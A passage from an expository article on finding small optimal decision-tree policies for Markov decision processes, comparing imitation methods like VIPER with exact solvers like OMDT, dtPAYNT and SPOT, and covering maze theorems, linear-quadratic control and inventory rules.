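| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1,219 s | 0 | 0.02 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 50 s | 0 | 0.66 |
| Frozenlake 4x4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 2 s | 0.04 | 0.29 |
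| Frozenlake 8x8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 98 s | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Frozenlake 12x12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no proof | at most 0.32 | at least 0.49 |
| System administrator 1 | 256 | 0.88 | 0.92 | no proof | at most 0.08 | at least 0.04 |
| System administrator 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 | no proof | at most 0.41 | unknown |
| System administrator, tree network | 128 | 0.57 | 0.70 | no proof | at most 0.30 | at least 0.13 |
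| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no proof | at most 0.20 | unknown |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | no proof | at most 0.48 | at least 0.62 |

Vos and Verwer conclude that OMDT's trees are close to optimal in 8 of the 13 problems. They don't define "close", but the eighth-highest score is 0.92. The count would be seven with a tolerance of 0.05 and five with a tolerance of 0.01. They also report that OMDT wins on 11 problems, including three ties at 1.00.

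In seven problems, the solver proved that its tree was optimal, so the division of VIPER's shortfall between the size limit and the search is exact up to rounding. On Frozenlake 4x4, VIPER falls short by 0.33, of which 0.04 comes from the size limit and 0.29 from the search. The best tree there matches the optimal policy at a tolerance of ε = 0.05, but the same calculation proves that no tree of depth 3 on the agent's coordinates does at ε = 0.01.

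The solver ran out of time on the other six problems. Vos and Verwer plot its upper bounds in a chart but don't print the values, so the table gives only the limits that follow from the best tree either method found. Some conclusions are still possible from these limits. For example, VIPER's tree for the tiger problem does worse than random play, and more than half of its shortfall of 1.10 must be a search gap.

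Since every tree of depth 2 is also a tree of depth 3 with some tests left unused, the best return can't fall as the depth limit rises. These are OMDT's results at four depths for five of the problems it solved:

| Problem | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozenlake 4x4 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Frozenlake 8x8 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 3D navigation | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
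| Traffic lights | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| XOR | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On Frozenlake 4x4, VIPER's depth-3 trees only match the best depth-2 tree. On Frozenlake 8x8, VIPER's average score falls from 0.90 at depth 2 to 0.83 at depth 3. A drop like this reveals a search gap without a solver or proof, and a modeller can look for such drops by running the same method with several size limits.

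### XOR and one-step-at-a-time trees

The XOR problem has the largest search gap of the seven solved problems, and copying a teacher is probably not the cause. Its states are 200 random points in a square. One action is right in the bottom-left and top-right quarters, and the other is right in the remaining two. A right action earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. The agent then jumps to a random point regardless of its action.

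Three tests are enough for a perfect policy, one on the horizontal position and then one on the vertical position in each half. The teacher's policy has exactly this form. A mistake loses the same amount of reward in every state, and the student can't drift into unfamiliar states because its actions don't affect which state comes next. Copying the teacher is therefore equivalent to maximising reward.

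The difficulty is that CART chooses each test by its immediate benefit. A first test at the middle of the square leaves each half with about equal numbers of both actions, so it seems useless until the second test is added. CART therefore tends to put the first test somewhere else because of chance patterns in the sample. VIPER's score of 0.34 means that its trees choose the right action in about 67% of states, although they may use up to seven tests. An algorithm that searched whole trees for the most accurate copy would find the perfect policy from the same teacher.

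### Why an exact copy can be ten times too large

A third method in the comparison shows that the size of an exact copy of a policy is a poor guide to the size of the smallest good tree. The method, *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020), turns a finished controller into a decision tree. It divides the states with one test after another until all the states in each group have the same allowed actions (*dtControl 2.0*, 2021). The tree represents the policy exactly and is not designed to generalise.

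On 3D navigation, this tool produced a tree with 68 decision nodes, while OMDT found one with seven that performs equally well. A modeller who had only the larger tree might wrongly conclude that the problem needs a complicated policy. Several policies may be optimal, and some may be far simpler than the one the planning software returns. Ashok and colleagues also found that the tool builds smaller trees when a controller allows several actions in a state and the tool can choose between them during construction. It then needs fewer than ten decision nodes in 5 of 10 case studies.

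Even when only one policy is optimal, a simpler one may do almost as well. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) describes a slippery maze in which the only optimal policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps, about 4% more. It steers the robot away from a staircase-shaped corner of the maze and chooses poor actions inside it, but these add little to the average because the robot seldom ends up there.

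### Leaves for places the tree never reaches

Imitation seems to be the main problem on Frozenlake 12x12. Vos and Verwer ran each policy 10,000 times and plotted the paths. The optimal teacher often goes through the right-hand side of the grid, and VIPER's tree has leaves for that side. But the tree is too small to reproduce all the moves that take the teacher there, so it almost never reaches those states. Those leaves are wasted, and the tree has too few others to avoid the holes on the left-hand side, where most of its paths run. OMDT's tree uses its leaves in the part of the grid it visits.

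This happens even though VIPER collects states from the student's own runs, partly because the data from the teacher's runs remain in the sample. The labels also assume perfect play afterwards, since Q(s, a) measures how good an action is if the teacher makes every later decision. A route through the right-hand side may be the best one for an agent that can follow it all the way but a bad one for a tree with eight leaves. More rounds of training would not change this, and Vos and Verwer describe the problem as inherent in imitation. They point out that the theory behind DAgger guarantees optimal performance in the limit only if the student's class is as expressive as the teacher's.

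VIPER's scores on this grid fit the explanation. They fall from 0.30 at depth 2 to 0.19 at depths 3 and 4, while OMDT's rise from 0.34 to 0.68 and then 0.81. At depth 2 the solver proved its tree optimal, so the expressiveness gap is 0.66 and VIPER's search gap is only 0.04, which means that almost all of VIPER's shortfall is due to the form of the policy. At depth 3, most of it is due to the search.

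### Where imitation wins

On tic-tac-toe, VIPER scored 0.80 in 21 seconds, while OMDT scored 0.43 in two hours. OMDT's own results show that the search caused this gap, because it scored 0.61 with shallower trees of depth 2. OMDT directly optimises the right objective, but on a problem of this size the solver ran out of time before finding a good tree. VIPER also scored slightly higher on the second system administrator problem, 0.59 to 0.58, but this difference is no larger than the variation between runs.

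VIPER also has a practical advantage. It needs only a teacher and a simulator, while OMDT needs every transition probability and reward. Nobody can write out all of these for most of the simulated robots and video games in the literature.

The two methods also complement each other, because a tree from VIPER raises the lower limit L and a bound from OMDT's solver lowers the upper limit U. Both limits hold no matter which method found the tree, so a modeller can combine the best tree from any source with the best bound from any other, as long as both concern the same problem and the same class.

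### Larger problems

Solving a mixed-integer program takes exponential time in the worst case. A better formulation can help, but Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that finding the best tree of a fixed shape for an MDP is NP-hard, so most computer scientists expect every exact method to become impractically slow on some problems.

Their own tool, dtPAYNT, gets its upper bounds differently. It takes a family of trees and allows, in each state, any action that some tree in the family would choose there. It then finds the best unrestricted policy under these rules, which is quick to compute. If that policy is no better than the best tree so far, no tree in the family can be better, and the tool discards them all. If the policy is itself a tree of the right shape, the tool keeps it. Otherwise it splits the family in two and repeats the process.

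dtPAYNT is certain to find the best tree if it runs long enough. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared it with OMDT on 21 problems at eight depths each, with a limit of 20 minutes. The two tools performed about equally on the ten smaller problems. On the 11 larger ones, which have up to about 10,000 states, OMDT never found the better tree at any depth, and on several it barely improved on a tree with no tests. In most runs neither tool finished its search, so dtPAYNT seldom proves that no better tree exists. But it often finds better trees than OMDT does, which lowers the upper bound on the expressiveness gap.

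Existing trees can also be made smaller. The same team took a tree with 236 decision nodes for a network protocol with 1.5 million states and used dtPAYNT to replace parts of it with smaller ones. The resulting tree had 22 nodes and a normalised return of 0.99. *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea. Such a search tries only changes near the current tree, so it can find a small tree but can't prove that none exists.

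### What SPOT certifies

*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into steps. It starts with some policy and calculates the value of every state under it. It then looks for the tree that would earn the most if the agent followed the tree for one move and the old policy after that. The next step starts from this tree. Because the old values are fixed within each step, the states no longer depend on one another, so the solver can calculate bounds for each state separately, using several processors at once.

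On the four-cell grid, one step is enough to reach an optimal tree. Under the policy "always right", the two top cells are worth 0, the bottom-left cell 99 and the goal 100. With these values and equal weight on each cell, the best tree with one test goes right in the bottom row and down in the top row, which is one of the two optimal trees.

The branch-and-bound search in each step converges to the best tree for that step, but this does not guarantee that the final tree is the best one. Xiong and colleagues prove that the whole process reaches an optimal policy, but their proof assumes that the class of trees can represent an optimal policy of the MDP, which is what a modeller wants to find out.

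The proof needs this assumption because it treats each state separately. An unrestricted policy can choose the best action for every state, so improving the action in one state doesn't force a worse action in another. This isn't true of a small tree, where many states share a leaf and must take the same action. A tree that looks best according to the old values may take the agent to states where it acts badly, and the process can then stop at a tree that isn't the best of its size.

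In the experiments, even the individual steps often lacked a certificate. Xiong and colleagues allowed five minutes for each step and kept the best tree found by then, and on average they left only half of the tree's parameters free to change. When they timed single steps separately, SPOT's search took 16 seconds on ten processor cores for a network protocol called FireWire, compared with more than three hours for the standard solver. No method solved even one step of tic-tac-toe or the tiger problem in about four hours.

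SPOT is therefore better at finding good trees than at ruling them out. With an hour per problem and trees of depth 3, it scored 0.84 on the tiger problem against OMDT's 0.81, and 0.81 on the second system administrator problem against 0.77. On FireWire it scored 0.64 when it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, but about −0.01 when it didn't, and OMDT alone scored 0.05. These figures can't fill the gaps in the earlier table, because the set-ups seem to differ. All the methods scored about −1.01 on tic-tac-toe in this comparison, whereas Vos and Verwer reported 0.43 for OMDT.

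### Proof without a model

*In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, AAAI 2025) shows that an exhaustive search is sometimes possible without a list of transition probabilities. The search can use a simulator whose workings are hidden, as long as it is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The user supplies a list of starting states, a grid of allowed thresholds and a limit on tree size. The search then finds the tree that reaches the goal in the fewest steps, or lasts the most steps in a balancing task, or it proves that no tree within those limits meets the goal.

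A tree shape with n tests allows up to Pⁿ × Aⁿ⁺¹ trees, where P is the number of possible tests and A is the number of actions. The method skips most of them based on how the simulator responds. Suppose a tree tests whether a sensor reads at least 1, and every reading that passes the test during a run is 2.3 or more. Raising the threshold to 2 would not change any test result in that run, so the search can go straight to 3. The search also stops a run once that run is certain to be worse than the best one so far.

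For trees of depth 2 that balance a pole on a cart, this reduced the number of simulated trees from 2.2 million to 49,000 and the average time from 3.1 seconds to 0.2. For swinging up a pendulum from 100 starting states, the time fell from 131 seconds to 24. The time still rises steeply with the number of thresholds per sensor. For the car in the valley, trees of depth 3 took 6 seconds with five thresholds and 446 with 20.

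If the search proves that no suitable tree exists, the proof applies only to the chosen thresholds and starting states. The pole-balancing results suggest how much the thresholds can matter. With ten thresholds per sensor, the search took 1,420 seconds on average, but with 15 it took only 10 seconds. Demirović and colleagues explain that with 15, the search quickly found a tree that balanced the pole for the full 10,000 steps and could then stop. A modeller who had tried only ten, and found no such tree, could have blamed the small size of the trees when the problem was the choice of thresholds.

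## A grid world where training misses the best tree

The exact methods described so far need either every transition probability or a deterministic simulator. Reinforcement learning needs neither, so one alternative is to train a tree by trial and error, directly for reward. Kohler and colleagues tested this in their 2026 paper on the limits of the approach. They used the four-cell grid, where they knew that a tree with one test is optimal (go right if x ≤ 1, otherwise go down). Q-learning, a standard algorithm, found an optimal one-test tree in only about 3% of runs.

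### Tests as actions

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms learn which action to take, not which tree to build. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) turns the tests of a tree into actions so that these algorithms can learn a tree. In an iterative bounding MDP (IBMDP), the state consists of the real state of the original problem and a lower and upper bound on each feature. The agent can take an original action or run a test such as "is x ≤ 1?". A test tightens one bound, leaves the real state unchanged and earns a fixed reward ζ, which may be negative. An original action has its usual effect and reward, and also resets the bounds to their widest.

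Suppose the agent starts in the top-left cell of the grid:

1. The bounds allow x and y to be anywhere from 0 to 2. The agent tests x ≤ 1.
2. The answer is yes, so the upper bound on x drops to 1. The agent moves right and the bounds reset.
3. The agent tests x ≤ 1 again. This time the answer is no, and it moves down to the goal.

If the agent's choices depend only on the bounds, they form a decision tree. Drawing the tree starts with the agent's choice at the widest bounds. If the agent chooses a test, the test becomes a node, and the same procedure applies to each of its two answers. If the agent chooses an original action, that action becomes a leaf. Topin and colleagues can therefore train a neural network to make the choices and then replace it with a tree that behaves identically.

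The value of ζ sets the trade-off between reward and simplicity. Topin and colleagues make it a small penalty, and give tests their own discount factor close to 1, so that testing costs almost no time. Kohler and colleagues use a single γ, so each test takes up a full time step, and an agent that tests before every move collects the goal reward only every other step. They compensate with a positive ζ. These are the returns of some policies with γ = 0.99 and ζ = 0.5, calculated from the rules of the modified grid:

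| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin between right and down, no tests | 98.3 |
| Best tree with one test | 73.9 |
| Tree with a second test on one branch | 73.7 |
| Test for ever, never move | 50.0 |
| Always right, or always down | 49.75 |

The one-test tree beats the other trees in the table whenever ζ is between about 0.02 and 0.98. With a penalty instead, the tree without tests would be best, and an algorithm would be right to return it. So the choice of ζ can produce a useless tree even if the search works perfectly.

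### Partial information without memory

The agent must act without seeing the real state. If it could see its own position, it would have no reason to run tests, and its actions could depend on the position in ways that no small tree reproduces. It must also forget what it has learned after each move, because every pass through a tree starts again at the root. Kohler and colleagues point out that this makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation, here the bounds, in place of the state. A decision tree corresponds to a deterministic memoryless policy, which gives one fixed action for each observation.

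Policies of this kind lack several properties that ordinary reinforcement learning relies on. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example with two states that look the same to the agent. Action A earns R in one state and loses R in the other, action B does the reverse, and the agent moves to the other state whenever it earns R. An agent that could tell the states apart would earn R at every step. One that always takes the same action earns R at most once and then loses R at every later step, while one that chooses by tossing a coin averages zero. So a random policy can be much better than any deterministic one, as in the table above. Kohler and colleagues still want a deterministic tree, because they regard interpreting random policies as an open problem.

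Singh and colleagues also show that there may be no single memoryless policy that is best for every state or observation. On the grid with ζ = 0.5, "always down" has a value of 99 from the top-right cell, while the one-test tree has a value of only 73.9 because its tests take time. At the goal, the values are 100 and 74.9. The tree is better overall because "always down" has a value of 0 from the left-hand column.

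This is a problem for Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values and moves each entry towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for what comes next. With the widest bounds, the agent could be in any of the four cells, so one entry must cover all four. Its value depends on how often the agent is in each cell, which depends on how the agent behaves during training. An agent that has reached the goal stays there, and at the goal moving immediately brings more reward than testing first. This experience probably pulls the estimates towards a tree without tests.

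### Why the general problem is NP-hard

Finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, trace the result to work from 1987 and 1994.

A logic puzzle called 3-SAT, for which nobody knows a fast general method, shows where the difficulty comes from. The task is to find truth values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause is a statement such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The puzzle can be turned into a game that picks a clause at random and shows an agent its variables one at a time. The agent calls each variable true or false, and wins as soon as a call satisfies the clause. It can't see which clause it is in or remember earlier calls, so it must call A the same way in every clause. A policy that always wins is a solution to the puzzle,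 so a fast method for finding the best policy would also solve 3-SAT quickly. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) proves that even deciding whether some memoryless policy is certain to reach a goal is NP-complete.

These results cover POMDPs in general, and those that come from decision trees might be easier to solve. The proof by Andriushchenko and colleagues for trees of a fixed shape mostly rules that out. But NP-hardness can't explain a failure on a four-cell grid. With tests on x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1, the modified grid has nine possible observations and six actions, so there are 6⁹ memoryless policies, or about 10 million, and a computer could evaluate them all.

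### The training runs

Kohler and colleagues tried six algorithms. Three were standard: Q-learning, Sarsa (which updates its table using the action the agent actually takes next) and policy gradient (which adjusts the probability of each action). The other three were "asymmetric" versions, which may use the real state during training but whose final policy depends only on the bounds. Topin and colleagues' deep-learning methods are also asymmetric. Each algorithm ran 100 times at each of 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1.

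None of the six algorithms found the one-test tree often. They most often returned a tree with no tests, as Q-learning did in almost all of its 100 runs at ζ = 0.5. Asymmetric Q-learning and asymmetric Sarsa did better than the standard versions. All six consistently found the best policy when ζ was below 0 or above 1, where that policy repeats a single action.

The 3% figure comes from another experiment with ζ fixed at 0.5. Kohler and colleagues tested Q-learning with 192 combinations of settings, such as learning rates and amounts of exploration, and ran each combination ten times for a million steps. The algorithm learned an optimal one-test tree in about 3% of runs. When the policy had access to the real state, the same algorithm learned an optimal policy in about 50% of runs on both the original and modified grids.

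Both percentages average over good and bad settings. With the best settings, asymmetric Q-learning and asymmetric Sarsa found the one-test tree in all ten runs, and policy gradient found it in four of ten. So the algorithms can solve the problem, but only after a search through hundreds of settings, even though the grid has only 32 one-test trees.

*Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy* (Loch and Singh, 1998) reports more encouraging results. Loch and Singh used Sarsa with eligibility traces, which pass each reward back to earlier choices as well as the latest one. On a maze with about 10¹⁸ memoryless policies, Sarsa found one as good as the optimum from an exhaustive method. On a smaller maze, they checked all 4,096 policies and confirmed that Sarsa had found the best. They stress that hardness results describe the worst case. Kohler and colleagues also included eligibility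 traces among their settings, but their best asymmetric runs did not use them.

### A control without hidden states

To test whether partial information caused the failure, Kohler and colleagues repeated the experiment on a classification task. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains how to write such a task as an MDP. The state is a training example, the action is a label, and the next example is random whatever the agent does. The task had four examples and two labels, and exactly one tree with one test was best. Standard Q-learning, Sarsa and policy gradient now found the best tree consistently.

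In classification, the agent's behaviour does not affect which examples it meets. If half of the examples within some bounds are red, answering "red" at those bounds is right half the time throughout training. The bounds therefore work as a proper state, and the task is an ordinary MDP. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) had already identified classification as an exception of this kind. In the XOR problem, the agent also jumps to a random point after every action, so direct training should avoid this difficulty there too.

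The control changes more than one thing, because moves on the grid have delayed consequences and labels don't. But Q-learning coped far better with delayed consequences when it could see the real state, so partial information remains the best explanation, though not the only source of difficulty. Building an optimal tree is NP-complete even for classification, as Hyafil and Rivest showed in a result cited by Andriushchenko and colleagues. With many features, there are also too many possible bounds to learn a value for each.

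### What a failed run is worth

Suppose a modeller thinks there is a 50% chance that a good small tree exists and that, if one does, each training run has a 3% chance of finding it. After one failed run, the probability that the tree exists drops to about 49%. After 100 independent failures, it is below 5%. But this calculation depends on the success rate, which Kohler and colleagues could measure only because they already knew that a good tree existed. On a new problem the rate might be 3% or 0.003%, and at 0.003%, 100 failures would barely lower the probability.

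The same thing happened on a larger task, balancing a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. Topin and colleagues had reported average scores of about 199 for directly trained trees of depth 2. Kohler and colleagues tried to reproduce this, and their best settings averaged 139 with one deep-learning algorithm and 53 with another. Their most common trees repeated a single action and scored about 10. The replication may not be exact, because the original paper left out some details, including how it limited depth. VIPER found a depth-2 tree that scored a perfect 200, so the whole shortfall was a search gap.

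### The best tree and the best copy

Imitation did well on the pole, but Kohler and colleagues also show how it can fail on the grid. All four moves are equally good at the goal, because the agent stays there and collects its reward whichever it picks. If an expert trained by Q-learning breaks ties by the order in which the actions are listed, it usually picks left there. The expert then uses three moves (right, down and left), but a tree with one test has only two leaves, so it can't copy them all.

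The expert also spends most of its time at the goal, so a tree that simply copies it tends to choose "left" in the right-hand leaf. That tree goes right when x ≤ 1 and left otherwise, and its return is only about half that of the best tree. The best tree chooses "down" in that leaf, so it disagrees with the expert at the goal, where this doesn't lower its return. When the expert broke ties at random, VIPER almost always found an optimal tree. VIPER's success therefore depended on how the expert broke ties, which has no effect on the expert's own return.

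### Imitation or direct training

Kohler and colleagues conclude that trying to overcome partial observability looks like a bad research direction. They recommend either imitation or trees whose shape the modeller fixes in advance, which gradient methods can train directly. Other researchers are still working on memoryless policies. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) presents a method for finding deterministic ones that is much more efficient than gradient methods on the problems it targets.

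The case against relying on imitation is that a small tree may waste leaves on parts of the expert's behaviour that it can't reproduce, as on Frozenlake 12x12. Topin and colleagues designed a driving task to show this. One lane of a road is safe but gives 10% less reward, and the other two have potholes. An expert weaves between the lanes, which only a large tree can reproduce. A small tree does best by staying in the safe lane, and direct training finds this policy. VIPER copies the weaving badly and hits potholes, and it got less reward than direct training at every depth limit tested. Large imitated trees can fall short as well. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), imitated trees with a size limit of 1,024 scored 488 against their teacher's 500 on pole balancing, but only about half their teachers' scores on two simulated walking and running robots.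 We can't tell from those scores alone which gap is responsible.

Fixing a tree's shape also has a drawback, because the modeller has to guess the right shape. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compared full trees with trees grown one node at a time, both trained to imitate a teacher. When both had the same number of nodes, and enough of them, the grown trees came closer to the teacher's reward.

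The advice is sound for a modeller who needs a decent tree quickly, but less helpful for one who wants to know whether a good tree exists. On the pole-balancing task, imitation returned nearly the same tree in every run, so repeating it added little information. Scores from direct training clustered near the top and bottom of the range, with the best trees scoring 160 to 175. A modeller who can do many runs can keep the best tree from either method.

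## Mazes and other problems whose best policy is provably simple

A failed search is weak evidence that no simple policy exists, but for some families of problems a theorem guarantees a simple optimal policy in advance. No black box can outperform an optimal policy, so the expressiveness gap here can't be positive, and any shortfall must come from the search. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) proves a theorem of this kind. Rudin also helped pose challenge 10.2, which the theorem answers for one type of problem.

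### The maze theorem

The agent moves on a grid of whole-number points in d dimensions, one step at a time along one axis. The maze contains k box-shaped obstacles with sides parallel to the axes, and a move into an obstacle leaves the agent where it is. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each move until it reaches the goal, so an optimal policy takes a shortest route from every starting point.

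Mansour and colleagues proved that every such maze has an optimal policy in the form of a decision tree of depth

O(log k + 2ᵈ)

with a linear test at each node. A linear test compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a number, as in "x + y ≤ 12". In two or three dimensions, 2ᵈ is only 4 or 8, so the depth grows with the logarithm of the number of obstacles, and doubling the obstacles adds about one test per axis. The distances in the maze don't affect the bound at all. A modeller can therefore calculate it from k and d without solving the maze.

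### The proof in two dimensions

In a small example that illustrates the proof, two overlapping obstacles form an L-shaped wall. One covers −2 < x < 0 and 0 < y < 12, and the other covers −2 < x < 12 and 10 < y < 12. The agent may walk along the obstacles' edges. It starts in the angle between the wall's two arms, below and to the right of the corner, and the goal is behind the corner at (−5, 15).

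1. Extend every edge of every obstacle into a line across the whole plane, and add a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. The example has vertical lines at x = −5, −2, 0 and 12 and horizontal lines at y = 0, 10, 12 and 15, which cross at 16 points.
2. The lines cut the plane into rectangular cells. No obstacle edge runs through the inside of a cell, so each cell is either entirely blocked or entirely free. In a free cell, the agent can reach any point from any other by correcting one coordinate and then the other.
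3. Some shortest route runs from crossing to crossing. To see why, take any shortest route and trace it back from the goal to the last point where it arrived at a line. The rest of the route lies in one free cell. Replace it with a route that first follows that line until it is level with the goal and then goes straight there. The new route covers the same horizontal and vertical distances, so it is no longer than the old one, and it turns at a crossing. Now treat that crossing as the goal and repeat the argument back to the start.
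4. Only the crossings matter now, and there are finitely many of them. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the distance from each one to the goal.
5. Build the tree. Its upper part finds the agent's cell by binary search, first on x and then on y. Its lower part compares the corners of that cell, adding the distance from the agent to the corner and the distance from the corner to the goal.

In the example, an agent inside the angle can go round the lower end of the wall through the corner (0, 0), which is 20 steps from the goal, or round the right-hand end through (12, 10), which is 22 steps away. From the point (x, y), the first route takes x + y + 20 steps and the second takes (12 − x) + (10 − y) + 22. The first is at least as short when x + y ≤ 12, so one linear test is enough to choose between them. Routes through the other two corners of the cell are never shorter.

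The result also holds when moves sometimes fail. Suppose that each move fails with probability α and leaves the agent in place. If s′ is the next point on the route, the expected number of moves from s is

V(s) = 1 + αV(s) + (1 − α)V(s′), so V(s) = 1/(1 − α) + V(s′)

With α = 0.2, each step takes 1.25 attempts on average. Every route therefore takes 25% longer on average, so the same routes remain the shortest and the optimal policy doesn't change. This requires the same α everywhere. If moves failed more often in one area, two routes through the same cell might take different times, and the swap in step 3 could add time. The failures must also be harmless, so the theorem doesn't cover Frozenlake, where a slip can carry the agent into a hole. Mansour and colleagues leave other kinds of noise as an open problem.

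### One tidy policy among many

The proof shows that at least one optimal policy is simple, not that all of them are. If the goal is ten steps to the right and ten steps up across open ground, there are 184,756 shortest routes. At most points along the way, "right" and "up" are equally good, so a policy that chose between them arbitrarily at each of those points would still be optimal, but its tree could need a separate leaf for almost every point. The proof uses an optimal policy that changes direction only at the lines and at a few borders inside the cells.

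All optimal policies earn the same return, so ordinary training doesn't push a neural network towards a simple one. A tree that exactly copies a perfect network could therefore be far larger than the maze needs, as in 3D navigation. The argument also requires some states to have more than one best action, because otherwise there is only one optimal policy.

### A maze with 100 obstacles

The bound applies to the depth of the tree, which is the number of tests on its longest path. With k = 100 in two dimensions, there are up to 201 lines in each direction, two for each obstacle and one for the goal. Each test in the upper part of the tree checks whether a coordinate is below, on or above a line. Eight such tests are enough to locate x among the lines, and eight more are enough for y. Comparing the four corners of a cell takes another three tests, so no path has more than 19.

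The whole tree is far larger and may have about 520,000 leaves. The lines can create 40,000 bounded cells, each of which the three comparisons can divide into eight leaves, and the outer cells, edges and crossings account for the rest. A person could check any one decision in a few minutes but could never read the entire policy.

These figures are upper limits for one way of building the tree, because cells inside obstacles need no leaves and neighbouring leaves with the same action can often merge. Mansour and colleagues leave open whether another tree could be much shallower.

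More dimensions make matters worse. The table applies the same calculation to other values of d, still with 100 obstacles:

| Dimensions | Crossings, at most | Corners of one cell | Tests in the longest path, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,401 | 4 | 19 |
| 3 | 8.1 million | 8 | 31 |
| 10 | about 10²³ | 1,024 | 1,103 |

Mansour and colleagues can reduce the 2ᵈ term to 2ⁿ if at most n coordinates of the starting state are nonzero. They suggest that a maze could represent the doses of several drugs given to a patient in intensive care, with unsafe doses as obstacles. With ten drugs, the theorem would give a useful tree only if most doses started at zero. Outside mazes, however, the number of dimensions is not a reliable guide, since some problems with a single state variable have no simple policy that performs well.

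### Does a tree count as interpretable?

In their 2025 paper on measuring interpretability, Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues call their policy interpretable because it is a tree, without checking that anyone can understand it. They cite user studies that found ordinary decision trees easier to understand than trees with linear tests.

For a single decision in a two-dimensional maze, I think the objection has limited force.

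At most three of the tree's 19 tests combine the two coordinates, and the weights are always 1 or −1. In ten dimensions, a test may add up ten coordinates and a path may contain more than a thousand tests, so knowing that the policy is a tree gives little assurance that a person can interpret it.

Ordinary tests, on one coordinate at a time, would be easier to read, but the theorem would fail. In the L-shaped example, the border between the two routes is the diagonal x + y = 12. A tree with ordinary tests has to follow it in small steps and needs at least 11 leaves in that one cell. Doubling every length in the maze roughly doubles the number of leaves, although there are still only two obstacles, so no limit that depends only on k and d can hold for ordinary trees. For a warehouse floor, a map with arrows may be easier to read than either kind of tree.

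### Linear rules for linear systems

Control engineers have had a guarantee of this kind for decades. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the linear quadratic regulator, in which the state x and the action u are lists of numbers and the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + eₜ

A and B are fixed matrices and e is random noise. The cost at each step is quadratic, xᵀQx + uᵀRu, so large deviations and large actions are both expensive. Over an unlimited horizon, the optimal policy is

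u = −Kx, where K = (R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA

The matrix M comes from a standard equation, the Riccati equation:

M = Q + AᵀMA − AᵀMB(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA

Suppose x is the difference between a room's temperature and its target, u is the correction, and A, B, Q and R all equal 1. The equation reduces to M² = M + 1, so M is about 1.618 and K is about 0.618. The best policy is to correct about 62% of the difference at every step. Noise increases the quantity being minimized but doesn't change this rule.

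The theorem assumes that the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic, the controller sees the whole state, and it can choose any u. A heater with limited power breaks the last assumption. Size matters here too, since K contains 100 numbers when there are 20 state variables and five controls, and in the same user studies, linear formulas ranked below decision trees.

Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample shows that linear rules can stop being optimal when only the assumption about information fails. The problem has linear dynamics, quadratic cost and normally distributed noise, but its two controllers don't share what they know. The first sees the state exactly, the second sees the result of the first's correction only through noise, and only the first's corrections are penalized. For one much-studied setting, *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025)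 lists a cost of 0.959 for the best linear rules (with a constant term allowed) and 0.167 for a pair of nonlinear ones. Linear rules can be optimal again when the penalty is larger, and *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2026) finds exactly where the change happens. For each amount of initial uncertainty, the optimal rules are linear if the penalty is at or above a critical value, and below it the first controller's optimal rule is always nonlinear. A modeller with this problem can now tell whether a linear optimum exists by comparing the penalty with its critical value.

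### When to reorder stock

Inventory control has an even simpler rule. A shop checks its stock at the start of each period and decides how much to order. An order costs a fixed charge K (a number here, not the matrix above) plus a price c per unit. Leftover stock incurs a holding cost, and when the shop runs out, customers wait and it incurs a shortage cost. In 1960, Herbert Scarf proved that under mild conditions the optimal policy needs only two numbers for each period, s and S. If the stock is below s, the shop orders enough to bring it up to S; otherwise, it orders nothing.

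*Stochastic Inventory Control*, a chapter of lecture notes, explains the proof. G(y) is the expected cost of having y units after ordering, including the price of those units and all later costs. Raising stock from x to y is worthwhile only if G(y) is lower than G(x) by more than K, the fixed cost of placing an order.

Suppose that the shop plans for one period. Demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9, each unit costs 1, a leftover unit costs 1 and a missing unit costs 5. G is lowest at y = 6, and the table shows how much higher it is at other levels:

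| Stock before ordering | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
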